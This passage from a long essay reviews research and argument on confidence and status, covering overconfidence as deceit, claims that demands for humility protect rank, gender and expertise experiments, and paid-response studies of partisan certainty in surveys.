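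The smaller studies are more convincing. In one, with 1,000 people and an analysis plan registered in advance, higher-class participants were more overconfident even on a task at which they did no better than others, which removes most of the problem with the arithmetic. In another, students took a trivia test and returned a week later for a recorded mock job interview. More than 900 people recruited online each watched one video and rated the applicant's competence. Higher-class students tended to be more overconfident, and overconfident students seemed more competent. Belmi, quoted in Therapy Toronto's *Study looks at effects of social class on confidence*, says that they also seemed more hirable, although they had done no better at trivia.

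These students were not randomly assigned their class or their confidence, so something else that goes with a wealthy upbringing, such as practice at talking to interviewers, could have impressed the judges. The Munich experiment with the coloured ball is better evidence that confidence itself impresses judges. Belmi and colleagues add a reason to care who has it. If wealthier applicants are surer of themselves, an employer with no prejudice could still end up favouring them.

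### Overconfidence as deceit

The essayist Duncan Sabien draws a moral conclusion in *Overconfidence is Deceit*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. False beliefs are costly on average, because people make plans based on them and can't reliably tell in advance which ones will turn out to be harmless.
2. Confidence and emphasis sway people whether or not the claim is true.
3. Someone who speaks too confidently will therefore tend to make listeners' beliefs less accurate, along with the beliefs of anyone those listeners go on to persuade.
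4. The speaker gains support at once and seldom pays for the error, partly because any reckoning comes much later.
5. A liar profits from other people's false beliefs in the same way and leaves them to bear the cost. Overconfidence is therefore a kind of deceit, and people should judge it by similar standards.

Sabien argues that the harm comes from the general practice of overconfidence, much as doping makes athletics unfair even when nobody can prove that it decided a particular race. Sabien does not claim that every overconfident remark does damage, or that all overconfident people are equally to blame, since some intend to mislead, some are careless, and some are doing their best. Sabien wants people to state their confidence in numbers where they can, and to speak up when a listener seems too convinced.

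The Munich experiment supports the second step, because a randomly coloured ball changed what employers believed. It also suggests that rivals are victims, which Sabien leaves out. Each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200%, so every point a lucky contestant gained came from a rival. Status works similarly when a group has only one leader to choose or one job to give.

The fourth step is an empirical claim, and Sabien supports it with little more than the example of politicians who break campaign promises. The fifth step is the weakest, because deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, and a self-deceived contestant does believe it, at least in part. Negligence would be a better charge, since a person who never checks how often their "definitely" turns out to be wrong may be sincere and still be at fault for the results.

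One reader who replied to the essay agreed that overconfidence is deceit but thought listeners should be mainly responsible for resisting it, because some people will always say false things and a norm of self-restraint favours those who ignore it. The reader proposed that in certain strict settings, people should keep track of who makes false claims and trust them less, and that public decisions should rely on the conclusions reached there. Elsewhere people should be free to be overconfident, because someone who is afraid of being wrong may never produce the occasional valuable idea. A listener could keep two scores for each speaker, one for false claims and one for good ideas.

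Self-deception makes this reply stronger, because people can't easily limit an exaggeration they don't know they are making. Restraint also puts anyone who tries it alone at a disadvantage. Another reader, an investment analyst, had moved to a firm that tolerated more overconfidence and had begun to overstate things too, because colleagues would otherwise have ignored the analyst's recommendations and bought riskier investments from analysts who sounded surer. Sabien accepts this point and does not ask anyone to hold back while others keep exaggerating.

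But overconfident claims do the most harm to people with the least time or training to check them, as Sabien notes. Institutions can protect themselves more easily. An employer can test every applicant on the skill the job requires, and then rely less on how they come across. *Why high class people can sometimes get away with incompetence*, published by Darden, the business school where Belmi teaches, suggests that companies should assess how well people collaborate and support others as well as how well they take charge. That would reward a wider range of people, but interviewers could still mistake confidence for skill, since an applicant can also sound very sure of being a good collaborator.

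The reply is right about who can best prevent the harm, but that doesn't excuse a speaker who knows better. Sabien's advice has little downside in places where listeners already track how often speakers are right.

### Whether the gains last

The employers in Munich judged each contestant after one sentence, and the online judges saw one video, so neither group could discover its mistakes and revise its judgments. Anderson and colleagues also found the advantage in longer-lasting groups, so it can last beyond a first impression, but people can work together for months without learning who was right about what. Whether overconfident people keep their status once others see their errors is a separate question, and may depend on whether they stated their certainty or only showed it in their manner.

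These studies also leave out how overconfidence can hurt the person who has it. The contestants only had to talk, but a trader or company founder has to act on an inflated belief, and can lose far more money that way than a good impression brings in.

Status probably doesn't explain all overconfidence. In the main Munich experiment, people who expected no interview still overrated their chances by about eight points. A lifelong habit of impressing others might explain that, but so might honest mistakes about how well everyone else had done. Moore and Healy also found that people tend to underrate their rank on hard tasks, which would be odd if they were trying to gain status.

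People also sometimes understate their confidence on purpose. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite an experiment by Thoma in which men did this to seem more likeable, when others would be able to see whether they had overrated themselves. The men evidently expected a group to dislike anyone who claimed too much.

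## The view that demands for humility protect rank

Suppose Ana joined the office two weeks ago. She tells her colleagues that the restaurant is definitely open, and an older colleague asks how she can be so sure. He may want to hear her reasons, or he may feel that a newcomer shouldn't talk that way, in which case he would be annoyed even if she had just phoned the restaurant. After a few such exchanges, Ana may start saying "I could be wrong, but I think it's open" about things she knows.

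The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that this happens often. In "Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence", a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he tries to explain why advice to be humble appeals to people so much. Unlike Sabien, who thinks people claim too much because it wins them support, Yudkowsky thinks many people claim too little, either because they dread failing or because others punish them for claiming more than their rank allows.

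### Fear of failing and punishment for overreaching

Yudkowsky calls the dread of failing "anxious underconfidence". One person he advised wanted to found a company and needed experience at a start-up. They had programmed in every previous job but would not claim to be a programmer, and talked about spending three months on practice problems before doing an interview. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview to see what happened. Another person liked physics but had set out to become a nurse because they were sure they could do nursing.

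He takes people's failure to test their pessimism, even when testing it would be easy, as a sign that such fear is a mistake. A reviewer of the book who recognised the feeling suggested that it also arises because people are blamed less for doing nothing than for a choice that goes wrong, and because they often count their mistakes instead of adding up what their successes were worth.

Other people impose the punishment, which Yudkowsky calls status regulation. Status is scarce, since not everyone can be in charge, so people resent anyone who acts as if they had more of it than the group has granted. Yudkowsky expects that good evidence won't protect a low-ranking speaker from put-downs, because if a clever argument were enough, anyone could talk their way to the top. He also thinks people need a certain rank before others let them aim for a higher one. An amateur who proposes a new treatment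 for winter depression breaks this rule merely by trying, and is told that the experts must have their reasons, even if nobody can name those reasons.

People can also protect their own rank by denying that anyone could do better. Someone who drops three juggling balls can conclude that they juggle badly, or that nobody can juggle three balls. The second conclusion is more comfortable, and it lets them feel superior to beginners who are still trying.

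Yudkowsky thinks that fear of failure and social punishment reinforce each other, because failing in public hurts more when others are waiting to call you arrogant. But someone who fears failure will probably give low odds of success even in private, while someone who fears only a rebuke may be quite sure in private and hedge in company, especially in front of superiors. The linguistic finding that people hedge more when talking to someone of higher status fits both fear of a rebuke and ordinary politeness.

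Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly his own experience. He says that about 90% of the time he finds himself telling people to be more confident, and about 10% of the time less confident. That ratio may only describe the people he talks to, and he agrees that commenters on the internet are often overconfident. He also hears many heated accusations of overconfidence and hardly any of underconfidence, though both are errors. He thinks critics who cared only about accuracy would complain about both.

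Critics may complain more about overconfidence than about timidity for reasons other than protecting rank. One reader suggested that groups learned to restrain the bold because a hunter who was too bold with a mammoth died at once, while one who was too timid went hungry and could try again. This is a guess, but critics have good reason to complain more about whichever error does more damage. Overconfidence is also easier to notice, because a person who keeps quiet makes no claims to object to.

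Yudkowsky is cautious about his own theory. He says he doesn't feel the emotion he is describing, that he doesn't fully understand it, and that a call for humility can be right even if the person making it has bad motives. He thinks people should spend most of their time arguing about the facts or betting on them. A friend who disagreed with him later won hundreds of dollars from him by betting.

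### Objections to a confident tone

Zack Davis makes the related argument in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* that politeness often means hiding information that someone would rather not hear, so people who try to be completely honest will sometimes be rude. His main example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as a young man. Niels Bohr, then one of the most famous physicists alive, asked to see Feynman before a meeting with the senior scientists. Feynman spent two hours telling him which of his ideas wouldn't work. Bohr's son later explained that Feynman was the only person there who wasn't afraid to say when Bohr had a crazy idea.

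Davis imagines a critic objecting that Feynman should have considered whom he was talking to, since a Nobel laureate was more likely to be right. Davis grants that authority is some evidence, but thinks dwelling on it distracts people from the physics. Davis later told a reader that this part of the essay expressed a worry that people police confident language to regulate status. Criticising confidence because it is unjustified makes a group's beliefs more accurate, but criticising it to keep people in their place will also target those whose confidence is justified.

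The Los Alamos story is Feynman's own account of himself, and it supports only part of this view. Nobody punished Feynman for his bluntness, and it got him a private meeting with Bohr. The other physicists held back, apparently out of awe, and the story doesn't show that anyone had rebuked them for disagreeing.

The reader who discussed the essay with Davis defended hedging with an example from work. While investigating a software fault, the reader told colleagues a belief about how a database behaved and added that it might be wrong. The belief was wrong, and that point turned out to be crucial. A flat assertion would have made colleagues less likely to check, and the team might have lost several hours. Davis agreed that people should say so when they are uncertain.

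They differed more over penalties. The reader was happy for people to lower a speaker's status for unjustified confidence. Waiting for the speaker to be proved wrong can take too long, and many claims are never clearly settled, such as how an election would have gone in colder weather. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every complaint about tone as a power play. A listener can often tell that nobody could have the evidence to justify 99% confidence, just as the reflective people in Palmeira and Heath's research doubted forecasters who sounded too sure. Davis answered that people who get into the habit of regulating status won't stop at unjustified claims.

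Penalties may protect participation as well as accuracy. In another discussion of hedging, a commenter argued that bold, unhedged claims can be a way of grabbing status at other people's expense, and that if enough members of a group do it, the more cooperative ones leave. On this view, a group could be right to discourage an overbearing tone even when the speaker has the facts right. It would lose some information, but it might lose more if people left.

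### How groups treat people who overrate their standing

Anderson, Ames and Gosling tested part of the status mechanism in "Punishing hubris" (2008). They studied groups inside and outside the laboratory, and ran an experiment that manipulated whether a person overrated their own status. When people overrated their status in a group, others liked them less and paid them less for their work. Most people judged their own status very accurately and so avoided the problem.

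*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, which Anderson published with other colleagues four years later, found that overconfident people gained status. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the later studies concerned people who overrated their ability rather than their rank. If a new analyst says she is very good at forecasting, her colleagues may believe her because they can't easily check. If she starts assigning them tasks at her first meeting, they know they haven't given her that authority. So a person may be able to gain rank by overrating their skill, as long as they don't act as if they already had that rank.

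"Punishing hubris" therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that groups guard status, but not his claim that evidence is no defence, because the people it describes were wrong about their standing. Ana has phoned the restaurant and is right about its opening hours. Her colleagues might still hear her "definitely" as a claim to rank, but the study doesn't test that.

Claiming too little is also risky. Anderson and Spataro (2005), in *Misperceiving Your Place*, argue that people who underestimate their place in a hierarchy fail to use the influence they have and can lose their standing. Someone who hedges everything to stay out of trouble may eventually find that nobody asks for their opinion.

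### The same words from men and women

If people police confidence by rank, they should react worse to the same words when a low-status speaker says them. Most of the experiments that keep the words the same have varied the speaker's gender. Gender is not rank, but many of these researchers assume that people grant women less status, especially as leaders.

An influential 1990 experiment by Carli seemed to confirm the prediction. Students heard a man or a woman argue, assertively or tentatively, that students should pay to use the college buses. Men liked the tentative women more and were more influenced by them, while a male speaker did equally well either way. Bongiorno, Bain and David point out in *If you're going to be a leader, at least act like it!* that later researchers paid little attention to the women in the audience, who reacted more negatively to the tentative women than to the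 assertive ones.

Bongiorno and her colleagues repeated the experiment in Australia with a speech on climate change by a fictional senator. For the tentative version, they added phrases such as "I think that" and "you know", and plenty of "um" and "ah". The assertive woman was as likeable and influential as the assertive man. Sounding tentative hurt only the woman, nearly the reverse of what Carli found among male listeners.

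Bongiorno and colleagues think attitudes had changed and people now expected a female leader to sound strong, judging her harshly if she didn't. The evidence is thin, because their two studies had only 167 and 66 participants, and in the larger one the key result for likeability barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048, where the usual cutoff is 0.05). Someone who says "um" a lot may also seem unprepared, so the tentative speeches didn't test uncertainty alone. Still, the direction of the result matters for Yudkowsky's theory, because a group that punished women for claiming too much rank should have preferred the hesitant woman.

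Manian and Sheth (2020), in *Follow my Lead*, ran a larger test with money at stake. About 1,000 people, some students and others recruited online, played a game and received written advice from a "team leader". According to the news site Inverse, the leaders gave identical advice and differed only in their gender and in how they talked about themselves, which ranged from self-deprecating to self-promoting. People followed the advice more often when the leader talked assertively, and they followed men and women at similar rates, according to Washington State University's *Study finds no gender discrimination when leaders use confident language* (2021).

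The participants had expected other people to be less likely to follow the female leaders' advice. When Manian and Sheth asked which wording they would choose as leaders, men were ten percentage points more likely than women to pick the most assertive one, according to the university's announcement. Expecting a penalty that doesn't occur is close to what Yudkowsky means by excessive fear, but the study doesn't show that women chose milder wording because they expected one.

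Negotiation researchers have tried to make that connection. Amanatullah and Morris (2010), in *Negotiating gender roles*, reported that women negotiated less assertively than men because they feared a backlash, and that the difference shrank when they negotiated for someone else. A close replication by Mazei and colleagues (2026) had mixed results. The gap between men and women, in both the backlash they expected and the salary they asked for, did not depend on whether they were negotiating for themselves or for someone else. The evidence that fear of backlash holds women back is therefore weaker than it looked.

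Women do seem to be penalized for some kinds of assertiveness. *The subtle suspension of backlash* (2016), a meta-analysis of studies of people who behaved dominantly, found that dominance made women less likeable relative to men by 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which is a small effect. The penalty was 0.28 when women expressed dominance openly, for instance by making direct demands, and about zero when they did so indirectly, for instance through eye contact. The penalty was larger, at 0.58, for people's willingness to hire them, though fewer studies had measured this. Dominance had the same effect on how competent men and women seemed.

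Giving an order is different from sounding sure of a fact, so these figures probably overstate what women lose by speaking confidently. The result for competence suggests that a confident woman can be as credible as a confident man even when people like her less. Being liked less still matters if those people decide whom to hire.

*Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (2026) casts doubt on a simple link between the penalty and social rank. In 2012, Livingston and colleagues found that White women lost status for behaving dominantly towards an employee but Black women did not. The 2026 study repeated the experiment with 1,996 people and found that both groups of women lost status, as did men. The leaders were dealing with their own employees, so they already had the rank to give orders. People may just have disliked how they treated the employee.

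### Experts and non-experts

Expertise is a more direct test, because it is supposed to entitle a person to sound sure. If audiences are regulating status, they should penalize certainty in non-experts and accept it from experts. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in "Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About", reported the opposite from three experiments in which consumers read recommendations from sources who differed in expertise and stated certainty. Non-experts were more persuasive when they were certain, and experts were more persuasive when they were uncertain. Their explanation was that people don't expect a novice to be certain or an expert to have doubts, so either one surprises them and makes them pay closer attention to the message.

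In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not reproduce the result. Certainty made experts an estimated 0.28 standard deviations more persuasive (plausible range 0.03 to 0.52) and non-experts an estimated 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.34). The ranges overlap so much that the study gives no good evidence that the effects differ. The researchers concluded that confidence makes any speaker slightly more persuasive, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

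Neither study found that non-experts lose influence by sounding sure. That counts against a strong version of status regulation, in which people punish anyone who sounds more confident than their status allows, in any setting. But someone reading a stranger's restaurant review has no rank to defend, and Yudkowsky's theory is about people who compete for standing in the same group. They might react differently when a junior member sounds sure.

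### Whether people claim too much or too little

Some readers accept that people resent ambitious claims but doubt that status is the reason. One said it annoyed him to see someone with no experience announce a great achievement in advance and be admired for it straight away. His objection was that the person would almost certainly fail, and he thought expert opinion was good evidence of that. This explains resentment of boasters well, but not resentment of someone who has shown good reasons to expect success, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about.

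Another reader defended deference, arguing that laypeople are sensible to ask about a speaker's credentials because cranks can produce arguments that a non-specialist can't refute. A third replied that people can protect themselves without putting anyone down, by saying that an argument seems to make sense but that they don't know enough to find a flaw in it, rather than saying that the speaker can't possibly know.

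Others think overconfidence is still the main danger. If half of a group is 90% sure that a claim is true and the other half is 90% sure that it is false, only half of them are right, so their average confidence is 40 points too high. One reader thought that most of the world is like this, and that job interviews and business reward overconfidence. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that company founders may need to hear about overconfidence, while people who have read a lot about bias may have overcorrected.

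Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, shows how hard it is to tell which error a group is making. One member was reading a book on confidence that quoted a speaker who kept apologising for mentioning an idea. The book asked whether the speaker was a man or a woman, and the member's first thought was that it must be an effective altruist. She distinguished telling people how sure you are, which the movement rightly encourages, from hedging out of anxiety. "I'm 70% sure" helps a listener, whereas "this is probably silly" mainly protects the speaker. The two can look alike, so a group that rewards careful hedging may also reward the anxious kind.

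Commenters on *Why defensive writing is bad for community epistemics* disagreed about the same movement. One thought that it was already well defended against people following the overconfident, and suffered far more from people not daring to stand out. Another answered that a norm against overconfidence is a weak defence, because the signals that fool people keep changing. Similarly, a reader of *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* thought its advice might help some people, but that users of LessWrong, the discussion site where it appeared, needed it least. None of these commenters had measured anyone's calibration, although a group could do so by recording its members' forecasts.

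### Telling policing from correction

Listeners may challenge a junior speaker more than a senior one for reasons other than status regulation. Suppose that senior staff are right 80% of the time when they sound sure, and junior staff 60% of the time. Listeners who know this should doubt a confident junior more, but only because rank is a clue to knowledge.

To tell whether listeners who demand humility are correcting errors or protecting rank, researchers would have to make the evidence visible and assign rank by lot. Everyone in a group might know that the speaker has a tip that is right 90% of the time. Some speakers would be leaders and others assistants, and all of them would say "I'm 90% sure". That confidence is exactly justified, so listeners who only wanted to correct errors would have no reason to rebuke anyone. If listeners rebuked the assistants more than the leaders, they would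 be protecting rank.

The same group could also hear some speakers who say 60% when their evidence supports 90%, and others who say 90% when it supports 60%. Under the Brier score, these errors are equally bad, each adding 0.09 to the expected penalty. Listeners who complained only about the overconfident speakers might still be honest if overconfidence did more harm in that setting, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a difference in how listeners respond to leaders and assistants.

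None of the experiments on gender or expertise does quite this. Manian and Sheth come closest. They kept the advice identical, but they measured whether people followed it, not whether they resented the person who gave it. Ana can run a rough version by telling her colleague that she has just phoned the restaurant. If he wanted her reasons, that should satisfy him. If he still objects to her tone, and has never objected when the manager says "definitely", he is probably defending rank.

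## The view that political certainty expresses allegiance

The fourth view of stated confidence is that people who sound certain about politics are often showing loyalty to a side, not necessarily seeking a higher rank within it. Ana's colleagues can find out by lunchtime whether the restaurant is open, but someone who tells friends that the president has "definitely" ruined the economy will rarely face such a test, and the friends may like the remark whether or not it is true. Similarly, a football fan who shouts that the home team is the best in the world is backing the team, and nobody nearby checks the claim against the league table.

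If this view is right, listeners should give political certainty little weight as evidence. Two people who contradict each other with complete certainty may also disagree less than they seem to.

### Cheering and believing

In *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, the philosopher Michael Hannon argues that a good deal of political assertion is cheering of this kind. In one survey he cites, researchers showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which photograph had more people. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, but Trump supporters were seven times more likely than Clinton voters to pick it, and 26% of Trump supporters with college degrees did so. Hannon doubts that they misread the photographs and thinks they took the question as a chance to stand up for Trump. Researchers call this an expressive response,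 an answer people give to show support for a side rather than to report a belief.

Cheering would also explain why people agree with statements that can't both be true. In a survey of about 500 Americans by Dunning and Enns, more than a quarter of liberals agreed both that Obama's policies had already created a strong economic revival and that Republican laws had made a strong recovery impossible. Only 6% of conservatives agreed with both. On another pair, 27% of conservatives and 10% of liberals agreed both that Obama's speaking skills were not enough to influence major international issues and that he had not used them enough to bring down the government of Iraq. People who carelessly agree with everything would also contradict themselves, but they would do it about equally on both pairs. Hannon suggests that people agreed with both statements in a pair to cheer for their side.

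He also claims that many people have no settled opinion about the policies they defend. In an experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats who heard that their party backed a very stingy welfare programme approved of it, and those who heard that it backed a very generous one approved of that. Republicans also followed their party. Yet participants insisted that they had judged the programme on its merits.

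"Expressing allegiance" could mean two things. A Trump supporter who sees the smaller crowd and calls it the larger one is saying something he doesn't believe, so his stated confidence differs from his actual confidence. Cohen's participants apparently believed what they said. Loyalty had shaped the belief itself, and they would probably have given a friend the same answer in private. Hannon acknowledges that sports fans usually know they are cheering, while voters often may not. He prefers not to argue over whether such easily changed opinions count as beliefs, and he doesn't claim that most political disagreement is insincere.

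### Paying people for the right answer

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have been unaware of the fall, or unwilling to give Reagan credit for it.

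Paying people for correct answers can help distinguish sincere beliefs from expressions of party loyalty. Suppose a Democrat knows that unemployment fell but gets 50 cents' worth of enjoyment from saying that it rose. Without payment, she says that it rose. If researchers offer her $1 for the right answer, she says that it fell, because the dollar is worth more to her than the enjoyment. A Democrat who sincerely believes that unemployment rose will say so either way. So if payment shrinks the gap between the parties' answers, some of the unpaid answers were not people's best judgment.

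Paying people for correct answers doesn't give them knowledge they lack, and their best guess may still be that things went badly under the other party. Researchers can therefore also pay a smaller sum for answering "don't know". If a question has four options and a correct answer earns $1, a blind guess is worth 25 cents on average, so someone who is guessing would do better to take 30 cents for "don't know". Someone who is 60% sure should still answer, because that is worth 60 cents on average.

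Hannon reports that in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015), small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by at least 60%, and that paying for "don't know" as well cut it by 80% to 100%. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise how little they know.

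Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked two nationally representative samples about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004 they surveyed 618 people and offered a randomly chosen group $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they surveyed 1,511 people, offering a third of them $2 per correct answer and showing another third a message that asked them to be as accurate as they could to help the research. A time limit made it hard to look up answers. Both the money and the message significantly reduced the gap between the parties' answers. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, printed in Washington Monthly, each reduced it by about half.

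The message's effect is more surprising than the payment's, because respondents who saw the message could still cheer for their party without losing money. If a polite request works about as well as $2, many respondents can't have been very determined to mislead anyone. Prior and colleagues think these people had been treating factual questions as questions of opinion.

They also describe how someone can give a partisan answer without knowingly saying anything false. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because Republicans are in charge, and stop there. If she wants to be accurate, she may notice that this reasoning is weak and search her memory for something better. Paying her for a correct answer would then change what she believes as she answers, rather than reveal a belief she was hiding. Political scientists have reason to take this possibility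 seriously because they widely accept that people make up many survey answers on the spot, as Bullock and Lenz note in their 2019 review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*.

Neil Levy and Robert Ross worry instead that the paid answers are the insincere ones. Respondents may disbelieve the mainstream view but repeat it for the money. Hannon replies that many of the questions in these experiments, such as whether unemployment had risen, had no obvious mainstream answer. His reply is weaker for highly charged claims, where the mainstream view is well known.

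Later studies of charged claims found that more of the answers were sincere. In "Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?" (2018), Adam Berinsky tried several ways of discouraging expressive responses. He tested Republicans on the rumour that Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats on the rumour that people in the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance. None of the methods made much difference, and he concluded that very few people were endorsing the rumours just to express their partisanship. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found that expressive responses widened the gap between the parties' answers only modestly.

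Hannon answers that Peterson and Iyengar offered less money than earlier researchers had and chose especially divisive topics. On such topics, he suggests, a loyal partisan might turn the money down as a further show of loyalty. This could be true of some people, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a gap that persists under payment would count as evidence of cheering just as a shrinking one does. Much larger payments would help settle the matter, since few people would give up $500 to make a remark that only a researcher will see.

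The findings are compatible if cheering is common on dry economic questions, where few people know the figure, and rarer on rumours that people have heard argued many times. But nobody has shown that this explains the difference, because the studies also differed in their payments and wording.

In a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan draws a gloomier lesson from the payment experiments. Nobody pays voters for accuracy, and one vote almost never decides an election, so real elections resemble the unpaid condition. If the wrong candidate's win would cost a voter $10,000, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, then voting on a false but pleasing belief costs that voter a tenth of a cent on average, so someone who would give the right answer for $1 may still vote as if they didn't know it.

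### Asking the same people again

The payment experiments mostly recorded which answers people chose, not how sure they said they were. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, the political scientist Matthew Graham (2022) tested stated certainty by asking people again later. If someone who says they are 100% certain of a claim in March firmly believes it, they should still say close to 100% in August unless they have learned something new.

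In the first survey, 1,749 Americans said which of four budgets was the smallest: foreign aid, Medicare, national defence or Social Security. Only 28% correctly chose foreign aid, and people who chose wrongly were nearly as sure as those who chose correctly. Graham asked again one to three weeks later. Among people who had claimed the highest certainty, 80% of those who had been right gave the same answer again, compared with 43% of those who had been wrong (Graham, *Abridged appendix to Measuring Misperceptions?*, 2022). People choosing at random would have repeated their answer 25% of the time.

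Graham then used a finer scale, from 50% to 100%, for other topics. Two of the surveys, with 2,999 people in all, covered disputed claims about vaccines, the climate, genetically modified food and COVID-19, along with basic science questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The table shows what happened to the answers that people first gave with 100% certainty.

| First answer, given with 100% certainty | Average probability they later gave it |
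|---|---|
| True, basic science | 96% |
| True, disputed topics | 93% |
| False, disputed topics | 77% |
| False claim that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the CDC, the US public health agency | 86% |

The CDC claim, which appealed to Democrats, was the most stable false belief in the study. Denial that the world has warmed was among the least stable. People who at first denied the warming later thought, on average, that it had probably happened.

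An average of 77% could arise if everyone became a little less sure, or if 77 people in 100 remained certain and 23 became certain of the opposite. In the second case, many of the 77 would be true believers after all. But many of the 23 would have been certain of a falsehood one month and certain of the truth the next, so their "100%" would have been very unreliable. Either way, a listener can't assume that a speaker who claims to be certain will still be certain next month.

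Graham thinks most of these people were making what he calls miseducated guesses. One Republican was 87% sure that Obama had never released his birth certificate, explaining that there would have been no controversy if he had. A year later the same person was 75% sure that Obama had released it. The first answer was a guess based on a weak reason that happened to come to mind that day.

Party loyalty did affect how stable people's answers were. In two surveys about political controversies, people who had been completely certain of a falsehood that suited their party later rated it, on average, 75% and 57% likely to be true. When the falsehood suited the other party, the averages were 29% and 33%. The groups were small, with 12 to 50 answers each.

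Respondents might have been cheering for their party both times, so Graham also offered a prize in one survey. As in the Munich interview experiment, respondents chose between winning the prize if their answer was right and winning it through a lottery, and their choices showed how sure they were. By this measure, people who had claimed complete certainty about a falsehood that suited their party had an average belief of 78% in it. The average was 81% among those who had claimed complete certainty about the wrong answer to an uncontroversial question, usually which party controlled the House of Representatives.

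These results fit poorly with the idea that partisans who claim certainty are mostly cheering. Partisans who cheer in one survey would presumably cheer in a later one, so cheering should have made answers more stable than they were. Paying respondents should also have reduced claimed belief in falsehoods that pleased a party more than in neutral ones, and it didn't. Graham infers that cheering mainly leads people to exaggerate how well they know truths that suit their side. It seems to do less to inflate their claims to believe falsehoods.

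Some of the excess certainty came from people not knowing how to use the scale, rather than from politics. Graham gave some respondents a 60-to-90-second exercise in which they read about a person answering a question on the price of petrol and learned which level of certainty suited that person's knowledge. The exercise made false answers about 40% more stable.

In a policy brief for George Washington University, Graham accepts that many people do believe the claims of QAnon, a movement built around a conspiracy theory. But Graham warns that multiple-choice surveys are a poor way to count these believers, because people will endorse false claims they have never heard before.

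### Why committed people feel surer

Party loyalty could go with overconfidence even when people aren't trying to show support for their party. In "Overconfidence in Political Behavior" (2015), the economists Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg analysed a survey of more than 3,000 American adults, comparing how sure people were of factual estimates, such as the unemployment rate, with how accurate they were. More overconfident people held more extreme political views, identified more strongly with a party, and were more likely to vote.

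Their explanation is that people underestimate how much their sources have in common. Suppose a woman is 50% sure of a claim, and a newspaper that is right 60% of the time reports that it is true. She should now be 60% sure. Five friends then tell her the same thing. If she treats them as five independent reports, each right 60% of the time, and leaves out the newspaper's own report, she ends up 88% sure. But if all five got the claim from the newspaper, she should have stayed at 60%. A person who often makes this mistake will become surer and more extreme, without any wish to please a party.

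The sociologists Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, point out that Ortoleva and Snowberg measured overconfidence as a fixed trait of each person, so they could not see whether people were surer on some questions than on others. Kozlowski and Van Gunten looked for such differences in a public survey of prominent economists at seven American universities. They used answers from 49 economists to 241 questions, mostly about policy. The economists also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 5.9.

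Kozlowski and Van Gunten identified the economists' main line of disagreement by checking which of their answers tended to go together. Economists who favoured a higher minimum wage, for instance, also tended to favour other kinds of government intervention. An economist counted as ideological if their answers fell consistently on one side of this line, and a question counted as ideological if it divided economists along that line. The question of whether to break up the largest banks divided them this way, but the question of how to measure well-being in low-income populations did not.

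On the most ideological fifth of the questions, the most ideological fifth of economists were on average 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth. For comparison, economists were about 0.9 points more confident on questions in their own field. On questions that had little to do with government intervention, the ideological economists were no more confident than their colleagues, and were slightly more likely to answer "uncertain". Both free-market and interventionist economists showed this pattern.

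Personality doesn't easily explain this, since a generally overconfident person should sound sure about everything. Kozlowski and Van Gunten suggest that ideology makes a question feel simpler. Asked about vouchers that let parents spend public money on private schools, a free-market economist may think mainly about competition, and an interventionist mainly about poor parents who lack the information to choose well. Each sees one strong consideration and little against it, whereas an economist who weighs both will feel torn.

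But the economists knew that the public could read their answers, so some may have sounded surer to show which camp they belonged to. The study can't distinguish this from simplification. It also can't show that anyone was overconfident in the usual sense, because most of the questions had no agreed answer to check against. Kozlowski and Van Gunten instead used agreement within the profession as their benchmark, reasoning that experts should be less sure where their colleagues disagree. By that standard, economists did fairly well as a group. The exceptions matter because an adviser from either camp could tell a government that an unsettled question was settled.

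### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Listeners in politics rarely learn who was right, so they have to judge speakers in some other way. The easiest way is to check whether a speaker agrees with them.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, using a task with no political content. In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. They said how sure they were, heard a recorded advisor say something like "I'm sure it was on the left!" or "I think it was on the right", and then gave a final answer. Half of them learned after each round whether they had been right, while the other half got no feedback.

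Without feedback on who was right, you can judge an advisor's accuracy reasonably well by how often they agree with you, as long as the two of you make mistakes independently. Suppose you are right 70% of the time. An advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with you on 62% of rounds, with both of you right on 56% (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). An advisor who is right 60% of the time will agree with you slightly less often, on 54% of rounds.

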